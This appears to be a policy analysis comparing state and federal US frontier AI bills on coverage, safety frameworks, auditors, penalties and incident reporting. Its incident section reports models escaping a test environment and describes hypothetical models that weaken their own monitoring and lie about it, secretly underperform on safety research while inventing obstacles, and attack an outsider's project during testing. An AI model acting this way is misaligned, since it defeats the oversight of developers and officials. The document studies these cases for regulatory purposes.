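Suppose Alder has no revenue, has spent $2 billion on AI in the past three years and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Birch had $800 million in revenue last year and trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Cedar had $20 billion in revenue last year, has spent $15 billion on AI in three years and has trained several frontier models.

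| Developer | State laws | June 2026 draft | July 2026 FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Frontier developer, not large | Not covered | Frontier developer, lowest tier |
| Birch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cedar | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

Alder has the money and the model, but a revenue test measures neither. Under the June draft, it would have had no duties, even after a theft of its weights. The July bill corrects that by making Alder a frontier developer, which must report on its releases and incidents. Alder is still outside the middle tier, although it has spent twice the required amount, because the bill requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue figures. If meeting either figure were enough, Alder would be a large frontier developer.

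Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is one such company. It raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

The July bill does not define "gross revenues", so Alder's status may also depend on whether interest counts as revenue. A company that holds an average of $1 billion at 4% interest earns $120 million in 36 months, so if interest counts, Alder is probably a large frontier developer. Otherwise, its status will change only after it starts selling something. Sales of $5 million a month would take it past $50 million in the eleventh month.

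Birch's revenue is above SB 53's cutoff for a large developer, but the cutoff applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. If Birch began a training run of more than 10^26 operations, it would immediately become a large frontier developer in California. Under the July bill, it would move up to the middle tier only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. California's AB 1 has a reported threshold of 10^25 operations, so it would cover Birch's existing model.

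Cedar meets every test, though its revenue alone would not put it in the top federal tier. A company with $20 billion in revenue but only $6 billion in AI spending would be in the middle tier and not need a licensed verification organization.

The measuring period also affects when a fast-growing company takes on these duties. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 does not become large until January 2029. Under the July bill, size is recalculated on the first day of each month, and the developer then usually has 90 days to comply.

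Another problem is how the House texts define an affiliate. California counts companies that control each other "directly or indirectly", while both House texts mention only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that would include a grandparent company but leave out a parent that owns the developer directly. If a technology company with $100 billion in revenue directly owned Alder, California would count the parent's revenue and the July bill might not. A court might well correct this result, but Congress could prevent it by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

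### Safety frameworks

A large developer's main standing duty is to publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risk, protects unreleased weights and manages its own use of its models. The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework, so it violates the law if it breaks a commitment it published there.

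This gives developers a reason to promise little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 through a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, sees no realistic way for California to require xAI to provide as much detail as its competitors do.

New York's requirements are slightly stricter than SB 53's. The New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's financial regulator also has some power to write rules. The July FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. A framework like xAI's might not meet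 those minimum requirements.

Both state texts and the June draft also cover how the developer manages risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The July bill drops this subject, though it still requires the framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The Under Secretary could presumably restore the rest by regulation.

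A developer may also change its framework. Suppose Cedar has promised not to release any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and its newest model does. Cedar could revise the promise and release the model the next day. It would then have 30 days under California and New York law to publish the new framework and a justification. The July bill sets the same deadline for the justification. State law therefore requires Cedar to disclose the reversal but does not prevent it. Under the July bill, the revised framework would still have to meet the federal minimum.

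### Reports at release and on internal use

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If Alder released its model in California, it would have to report which languages the model supports, but it would not have to say whether it had tested the model for help with weapons.

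The July bill has the same list for everyone, including risk assessments. However, it requires only assessments conducted under the developer's safety framework. Alder does not need a framework, so it could probably leave those lines empty.

The rules against false statements differ too. SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement anywhere about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The July bill prohibits only knowing falsehoods in the transparency report. If Cedar's chief executive told a television interviewer that a model had passed tests it had failed, the statement could violate California law but not this part of the federal bill.

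Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. In California and New York they must keep the redacted information for five years. The July bill also requires them to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so that at least one official can judge whether the redactions were justified.

A model that a company uses only internally is not released, so it does not trigger a transparency report. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. New York and the July bill allow a different schedule only if the regulator agrees. The June draft directed CAISI to create a channel for such reports but did not clearly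 require anyone to use it.

These summaries are confidential. An analysis for the California Legislature records that late amendments to SB 53 took internal-use assessments out of public disclosure.

None of this applies to Alder, because only large developers owe the summaries. A company with no revenue is the most likely to use its model only internally, since it has no customers. So if Alder used its model every day to design a successor, it would owe neither a transparency report nor an internal-use summary under any of these texts. Officials would learn about the model only through an incident report or a whistleblower.

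### Registration

New York requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. Illinois has a similar program, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, while California and the June draft do not.

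The July bill adopts New York's approach for large developers, with yearly renewal and a public list of the companies that have filed. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more and often has none.

Registration is useful mostly because it lets officials know whom to call. It would be more useful if it covered a smaller company like Alder, since the government already knows how to reach the largest AI companies. Extending it to the lowest federal tier would create very little work for a developer, because the form requires no technical information.

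### Audits and licensed verifiers

California has no audit requirement. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final act left the audits out. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, and AB 1 would reportedly place outside auditors in large AI companies in California.

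The July FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it followed its own framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. If Cedar promised to test its models for dangerous skills once a year and did so, it would pass the audit, but the IVO might still conclude that it should test every month.

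To obtain a license, an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must explain the tests and methods it will use, how it will prescribe corrections and check that they happen, how it will keep its methods current, and what qualifications its staff have. The Under Secretary then has to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Once an IVO is at work, a normal cycle runs as follows:

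1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

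If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

A model meets the IVO's standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose Cedar expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, and the IVO estimates a 1% chance that it causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would keep passing until the chance of catastrophe reached 5%. Many people would want a stricter limit, and the bill does not specify how to value deaths or whether benefits to the developer count the same as benefits to the public.

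A very large developer must have a licensed IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. This avoids a flaw in the June draft, which set the deadline at one year after enactment whether or not any licensed IVO existed. But a slow Under Secretary could postpone the duty indefinitely.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence", which Bullock considers too vague to prevent this. It also gives no state agency explicit power to write better rules. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008, when they gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

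The July bill copies most of that wording for its annual compliance audit. It adds that neither company may have a financial interest in the other and that payment may not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to write a lenient report. The bill's detailed rulemaking powers concern IVOs, so Bullock's criticism of Illinois still applies to much of the federal middle tier.

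The bill says that the developer "retains" the IVO but does not say who pays it. Presumably the developer does. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that stays quiet about a problem to please a client therefore risks its whole business.

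Two features weaken that safeguard. First, IVOs will have very few potential clients. If five companies meet the top size test, an IVO that offends one of them loses a fifth of its possible market. Second, the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that results from willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An investor or a city that lost $1 billion in property could not sue the IVO.

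Supporters of licensing think private verifiers will keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the July bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office collects reactions to the bill in *What They're Saying*, where Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom calls for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The immunity provision complicates that argument because lawsuits are one of the usual ways to hold a company accountable for outcomes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also supports the bill but wants some auditing provisions clarified.

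Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

Bullock noted that under the June draft, CAISI could penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The July bill improves on this by requiring the developer to respond to the IVO's findings and the IVO to judge the response, but it still doesn't plainly require the developer to correct precautions the IVO finds inadequate. Cedar could reply that it intends to change very little, receive an unfavorable opinion, publish the summary and carry on.

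If the danger amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. If it were less urgent, the developer would face mainly bad publicity. Adding one sentence to the bill, requiring developers to carry out the recommendations or justify an alternative that the Under Secretary accepts, would close most of this gap. Bullock nonetheless called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting that some flaws remain.

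The system also depends on an office that does not yet exist. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current budget is $15 million. The sponsors' summary of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, mentions no funding for the Under Secretary who would write the rules, license the IVOs and read their reports. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes the bill on this point.

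### Penalties

| Law or bill | Outside audit | Registration | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None | Every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual | Yes | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Licensed IVO, every six months | None | $1 million per violation per day |
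| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Annual audit; IVO for the top tier | Annual | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register |

In California and New York, the main civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The New York text states this limit explicitly, and an analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53's penalty the same way. If Alder released its model without a transparency report, it would break the law in both states but would not face that penalty. The federal texts apply theirs to every frontier developer, which may be their most important change for Alder.

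The state penalties are tiny for Cedar, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Late amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and also made internal-use assessments confidential.

If Cedar published its framework 100 days late, it could owe $100 million under the July bill, because its penalties accrue daily, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal approach may be less stringent, because the states might charge several violations in one day while the June draft limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That difference seems unlikely to matter much, since federal prosecutors could also charge each violation separately. Except in a long dispute, bad publicity and the risk of an injunction will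 probably influence a company of Cedar's size more than any of these fines.

The July bill's penalties for the top tier also seem to contain a mistake. The list of provisions a developer can violate includes one that only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and requires nothing of developers. The list omits the next provision, which requires developers to keep records for five years.

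### Regulating companies instead of models

Some writers would look at the company first instead of using it as a second filter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the main trigger be a characteristic of the developer, such as a very large yearly budget for AI research and development.

They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. They also argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, which rules about individual models address poorly. A thief who enters a badly guarded network may take several models and the research behind the next one. A company may use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or combine modest models into a powerful system.

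The standing duties in this section support the argument, because a safety framework, a security program and an audit all concern how a company behaves. Spending is also a good way to identify frontier developers, because they cannot stay at the frontier for long without it. A pure spending test of $1 billion over three years would put Alder and Cedar in the same group. It would also include Birch if Birch had spent that much, even though its models fall below the compute threshold.

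Critics usually object that a small company can build a dangerous model. A startup that distilled a leading model for a few million dollars would not meet any spending test. Defenders can answer that such models tend to copy abilities that a large company developed first, so officials who watch the large companies will get some warning. This warning helps officials prepare, but it does not make the startup test its model or protect the weights.

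A spending test can also cover companies that don't develop frontier models, such as a bank that might spend $1 billion on fraud-detection software. Ball addressed this in a draft federal statute by counting only spending that is predominantly for frontier AI research and development. The July bill counts spending on all AI development, but this is less of a problem because a company must first cross the compute threshold. A carmaker that trained one frontier language model would still fall into the middle tier largely because it had already spent $1 billion on self-driving software.

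Companies can also arrange their ownership to stay below a limit. Ball's draft treats two companies as affiliates once one holds 25% of the other's voting interests. The July bill refers to control without giving a percentage. If a cloud computing company held 30% of the votes in Alder, the two would be affiliates under Ball's definition, but under the July bill they could dispute whether that stake amounts to control.

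A law that regulated only companies would still need some rules for individual models, because users and officials want to know what a particular release can do and cannot learn that from a company's general policy. The July bill's combination of a model test and company tests is therefore reasonable in principle, but it has two weaknesses. A company must meet the model test first, so a rich developer with an efficient model has no duties at all. A company with enormous spending can also avoid the heavier duties by having no sales.

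## What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws and the July FRONTIER Act require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, although company size determines who must publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Even Alder, the invented company with no revenue, would have to report them. If intruders copied the weights of Alder's model but the theft caused no injuries, Alder would have to report it under the July bill but not under California's law, which counts a theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury.

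### Three definitions in five texts

| Event | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or changing or taking them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts | Counts |
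| Model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Not listed | Same as the states |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts | Not listed | Counts |
| Failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | Not listed | Counts | Not listed |

The state definitions match almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill all list the same four kinds of event.

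New York started with a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that legislators passed in 2025, in which the term "safety incident" covered actual critical harm and four other events: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use. Any of those four counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

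The New York State Senate's amendment replaced that definition with California's. This made New York's rules more consistent with California's but removed most of the early warning New York would have had.

### Access to the weights

The two House texts count any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, any unauthorized change to them and any exfiltration, meaning the removal of a copy. Intent doesn't matter, so a company would have an incident to report if an engineer broke its rules by copying the weights to a personal laptop to work over the weekend. If the company hired a security firm to try to break into its network, a successful break-in would not count, because the company had authorized the attempt.

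In the state laws, the words "that results in death or bodily injury" come after the whole list, so they most likely apply to access, changes and theft alike. A single injury is enough to meet this requirement, but financial loss alone is not, however large. If thieves used stolen weights to take $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, the theft of the weights would not meet this part of the definition, and the loss would fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk.

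The injury requirement also delays the report. Thieves who want a model's help with a weapon may take months to injure anyone, and the developer may never find out that its model was involved. California officials would then learn of the theft too late to act on it, or not at all.

None of the five texts covers a failed attempt to steal model weights, so a developer would not have to report one even if the intruder nearly succeeded.

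### Loss of control

All five texts use the phrase "loss of control", but none defines it. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control when it can no longer stop or correct a model. On a broad reading, the developer loses control whenever a model exceeds the limits it was given, even if an engineer shuts the model down a minute later.

The rest of the statutory language doesn't settle the question. The definitions of catastrophic risk refer to a model "evading" the control of its developer or user. A lawyer could argue that the drafters chose a different phrase for incidents because they meant something different, perhaps a more lasting failure. Another could reply that a developer has lost control of a model that has evaded its control.

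The texts also do not specify whose control counts. Suppose a customer tells a coding agent to clean up a database and the agent deletes it. The customer has lost control in an everyday sense, but the developer could still switch the model off. Whose control counts rarely matters in California, because incidents like this seldom injure anyone. Under the July bill, it could determine whether developers file a few reports a year or thousands.

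No text requires proof that the model intended to escape, so an escape caused by a simple software fault could count, and none excludes tests. Developers sometimes put a model in a mock environment with a deliberate weakness, inside a second environment that is properly sealed. A model that gets out of the mock environment but not the sealed one is probably still under control. If it gets out of both, it has actually escaped, and the broad reading would require a report.

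Congress would do best to define "loss of control" in the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the listed topics don't include the meaning of that phrase. A suitable definition could cover any model that acts outside an environment its developer had confined it to. This would exclude the database deletion, since the customer had given the agent access to the database.

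### Deception of the developer

The state definitions and the July bill cover a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, even if the deception fails and nobody is injured. This is the only part of the state definitions that can apply before any harm occurs, and it is also the part with the most conditions.

The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Openly refusing an order does not qualify, and breaking through a barrier without misleading anyone probably doesn't either. Lying to a customer, an outside tester or a stranger is not enough.

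The deception must also serve to subvert controls or monitoring, which seems to make purpose a requirement. Developers can look for evidence of purpose in the reasoning many models write out before they act, but that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. A regulator could instead consider what the deception was likely to achieve, although the statutes don't clearly permit this.

Behavior in a test falls outside the definition only if the test was "designed to elicit" it. Suppose Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, builds a scenario to see whether its model will disable a monitor and lie about it. If the model does, Cedar has no incident to report, but the exclusion does not apply if the model does the same during an ordinary test of programming skill.

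Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that hides a failed software check from its supervisors has deceived them and defeated a control, but the connection to 50 casualties is remote. The connection is much stronger if a model falsifies a log while copying its own weights to another computer. Most real episodes will fall between these examples, and the developer makes the first judgment about its own model. The definitions do not set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

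### Catastrophic harm and customer misuse

The state laws and the July bill also count harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes as a critical safety incident. This requires no proof of intent and has no exclusion for tests, but the harm must come from one of the causes listed in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The harm probably also has to reach the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose a customer gets Cedar's model to help make a pathogen, and 40 people become seriously ill. On a literal reading, no catastrophic risk has materialized. The customer stole no weights, Cedar kept control of the model, and the model did not deceive Cedar, so neither the state laws nor the July bill would clearly require a report.

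A regulator could reasonably argue that the customer's plan had threatened far more than 50 people and that the 40 illnesses resulted from that risk. But a duty to report an attack with a biological weapon shouldn't depend on that argument.

The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would cover this case, because it counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". If Cedar had trained its model to refuse such requests, that measure failed. But the draft sets no minimum severity. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and its safeguards failed in one of every million, there would be 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year, most of them trivial. The July bill added deception and catastrophic harm but dropped this category. Dropping it avoided the large number of reports but also removed the coverage of serious misuse.

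Most ordinary malfunctions fall outside all the definitions. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose of a drug and the patient dies, the incident involves no theft, escape or deception. It would count under the June draft only if the error was also a failure of a risk-mitigation measure.

### Near misses and dangerous capabilities

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and a capability finding is evidence of what a model could do. Neither is generally a critical safety incident. If Cedar's testers find that its newest model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, they have found a danger, but nothing has happened yet. State officials might learn of it from the periodic summaries that large developers submit on internal use, or from the transparency report at release.

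According to the California Legislature, SB 53 originally defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but amendments merged that definition into the definition of "catastrophic risk".

A federal bill from June 2026 would restore the concept and make such findings reportable. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented it as a way for the government to learn when something goes wrong (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, introduced on June 25 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill sets no compute threshold and would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers, based on capability or other measures.

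Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), developers would have to report several kinds of "reportable activity":

- A model's apparent attempts to escape oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems.
- Theft of weights, and attempted theft if the developer reasonably thinks it had a credible chance of success.
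- Capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research in a way that may endanger the public.
- Near misses that only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, kept from becoming serious.

The Secretary could add to the list by regulation.

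The capability provisions would apply even to models that have never misbehaved. If the Secretary had designated Anthropic's Mythos as a covered model, its reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities would probably have been reportable before its release.

The provision on AI research is weakened by the word "unprompted". Employees normally tell a model what research to do, so a model might automate most of a company's research without ever meeting that condition. Removing the condition would solve the problem, but it would also make reports routine at the largest companies.

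The near-miss provision applies when a developer's safeguards fail and only luck prevents a disaster. It would apply, for example, if a model gave full instructions for a weapon to a novelist who had no wish to build one. If a filter had blocked the answer, the safeguards would have worked and the provision would not apply, although the developer might still have to report the model's underlying capability.

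The bill's exclusion for tests is narrower than the states'. The developer must show that a test designed to elicit the behavior was its only cause, that the model was not in production use, and that the behavior does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. The exclusion also applies only to the category on evading oversight and similar behavior, so a dangerous capability is reportable even if it appears in a test designed to find it.

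### One real escape and three invented cases

A real escape in July 2026 and three invented cases involving Cedar show how much the choice of definition matters. The table assumes that each model was trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model and that the Secretary had designated it under Moran's bill.

| Event | State laws | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
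|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: OpenAI models escape from a test environment | Probably not | Yes | Probably, as loss of control | Probably |
| Invented: Cedar's model attacks an outsider's software project during a test | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| Invented: Cedar's agent weakens its own monitoring and then denies it | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| Invented: Cedar's model secretly does poor work on safety research | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |

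None of the four clearly meets California's definition, which was already in force when the OpenAI models escaped.

#### The July escape

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The models reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

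The escape does not meet the states' definition of loss of control because no death or injury was reported. The models clearly got past OpenAI's controls, but the states' deception category also requires that they misled OpenAI, and entering another company's systems is closer to intrusion than to deception. If the models had hidden their activity from OpenAI, the case for a state report would be much stronger, because an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes of catastrophic risk.

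Under the July bill, loss of control requires no injury, so the escape probably qualifies. OpenAI's best counterargument would be that it could have shut the models down at any time, if that was true. The sponsors appear to favor the broad reading. Houchin called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. However, courts often give such statements little weight, and Congress could easily write the broad reading into the bill.

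Hugging Face stores model weights, so a model that escaped into its systems might also reach weights that another developer had not published. Under the July bill, unauthorized access by a model would presumably count just as access by a person does. The developer of the frontier model whose weights were exposed would then have to report the incident, because the U.S. House text requires each developer to report on its own models.

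The escape would also meet the June draft's definition, since the test environment was a safeguard that failed. Moran's bill covers getting around safeguards and seeking unauthorized access to systems. OpenAI might invoke the exclusion for tests, but it would have to show that the test alone caused the behavior and that the models would not do something similar in use. That would be difficult after the models had entered a real company's systems.

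#### An attack on an outsider during a test

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the hacking skills of Cedar's model, giving it internet access and turning off its cyber safeguards. The model submits malicious code to a real software project and lies to its maintainer, but nobody is hurt.

The model deceived an outsider, not Cedar, so the event does not fall under the deception category in the states or the July bill. Without an injury, it does not meet the states' definition of loss of control either. If the model had lied in the same way to Cedar's monitors, the deception category might have applied.

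It is harder to tell whether the July bill's loss-of-control category applies. The model attacked a project that nobody had meant it to attack, but it did not escape, because the laboratory had given it access to the internet. The laboratory was the model's user at the time, and the bill does not specify whether a user's loss of control counts. The June draft is no clearer. The cyber safeguards were off, so they did not fail, but one could describe the model's training to behave honestly as a risk-mitigation measure that did fail.

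Moran's bill would probably require Cedar to file a report, either for an attempt to gain unauthorized access or for a cyber capability. Cedar could invoke the exclusion for tests only for the access attempt, and it would have to show that the model would not behave similarly once deployed.

#### An agent that weakens its own monitoring

Suppose an AI agent at Cedar treats a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, then falsely denies having done so when an engineer asks.

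Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the deception category in the state laws and the July bill. The agent weakened its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, so the exclusion for tests does not apply. But the agent lied after it had already weakened the monitoring, and if it had instead admitted what it had done, there would have been no deception. A regulator could argue that the lie helped keep the monitoring weak, while Cedar could argue that the lie played no part in weakening it.

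Cedar might also argue that the agent was only trying too hard to finish its task. The agent's purpose would then be in dispute, and so would whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. An agent that can turn off monitoring could do much worse next time, which seems a sufficient reason to tell a regulator, but the definitions are narrower and depend on what the episode itself demonstrated.

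The case meets the June draft's definition because monitoring is a risk-mitigation measure. Moran's bill covers attempts to get around safeguards, though Cedar could argue that an agent that thinks it has permission isn't attempting that. The false denial would probably be reportable anyway as deception of an operator.

#### Hidden poor work on safety research

Suppose Cedar's model does worse work on safety research than on other research and hides the difference. Staff notice the model inventing obstacles, and Cedar then builds a test that confirms the difference.

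The model deceived its developer by inventing an obstacle. But the state laws and the July bill require that the deception serve to subvert controls or monitoring, and poor research does not obviously subvert either. Cedar's monitors may have missed the behavior, but going unnoticed by a monitor is different from tampering with it. The argument that sabotaging safety research subverts the future controls that research would produce makes sense as a matter of safety but stretches the text.

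The exclusion probably covers the test that confirmed the gap, since Cedar designed that test to reveal this behavior. The exclusion would not cover what staff saw during ordinary work. The June draft might apply if the monitors, which are risk-mitigation measures, failed to catch the problem. Moran's bill would probably require a report because operators were deceived.

If the model had openly refused the work, Cedar would have had nothing to report under the state definitions. Those definitions are right to treat an open refusal differently, because a developer can respond to a refusal but may rely on bad research for months.

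### How broad the definition should be

In SB 53, California's legislature found that timely reports would help the government respond if a model developed capabilities that may threaten the public. The injury requirements work against that aim, because a report filed after a stolen or escaped model has hurt someone is mostly a record of what went wrong. Reports of theft, escape or deception that has not injured anyone are most likely to give officials time to act.

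Narrow definitions have advantages. A small state office can read 20 reports a year carefully, but not 36,500. Injury is also fairly easy to verify, while developers and officials could argue for weeks over whether a model had escaped control. Reports about security flaws are useful to hackers, so collecting thousands of them in one place is risky.

A broad definition may also discourage developers from looking for problems in their models. If developers must report every dangerous capability to the government, the company that tests most thoroughly will file the most reports and may look the most dangerous. The states' exclusion for tests of deception reduces this problem. Moran's bill has no such exclusion for capabilities, but the reports would be confidential, which should limit the damage to a company's reputation.

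Reporting also gives developers a reason to train models not to attempt escapes. This training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model to avoid detection. The number of reports would fall in both cases, so officials could not treat a decline as proof of progress.

These considerations suggest different rules for different events. Theft of a frontier model's weights should be rare and is serious whether or not an injury follows, so the July bill is right to drop California's injury requirement. The same is true of a model that leaves an environment its developer had confined it to. For deception, Congress could drop the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk when a model has disabled a control or a monitor. The developer would then have to report a clear event without first deciding how much it had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

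Minor failures, such as a chatbot answering a question it should have refused, are too common to report individually. Officials could use monthly counts of each type to see whether they were becoming more frequent. Serious misuse by customers needs its own category, with a threshold well below 50 casualties.

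## Reporting an incident: deadlines, recipients and follow-up

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts, because a company may not learn of a theft for weeks.

### What starts the clock

No law or bill measures its reporting deadline from the incident itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but does not define discovery. If an engineer sees a suspicious log entry on Monday and the company's lawyers conclude on Friday that an incident occurred, the company could claim that the 15 days began on Friday.

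The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, leaves less room for delay. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Reasonable belief usually comes first and presumably sets the deadline, though the word "or" lets a developer argue for the later date. The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives avoids that argument by using reasonable belief alone.

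| Law or bill | Ordinary deadline | Deadline for imminent danger | Recipient of the ordinary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
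| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 24 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Set by the Secretary | Secretary of Commerce |

The source for the Illinois entry is the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the source for the June draft's starting point is the Future of Privacy Forum.

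Counting the deadline from discovery or belief favors developers with poor monitoring, because they find out about incidents later and can report them later without missing it. Large developers must at least explain in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, but Alder, the invented company with no revenue, doesn't need a framework.

### The 24-hour notice

The shorter deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. California and New York require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The July bill specifies a law enforcement agency.

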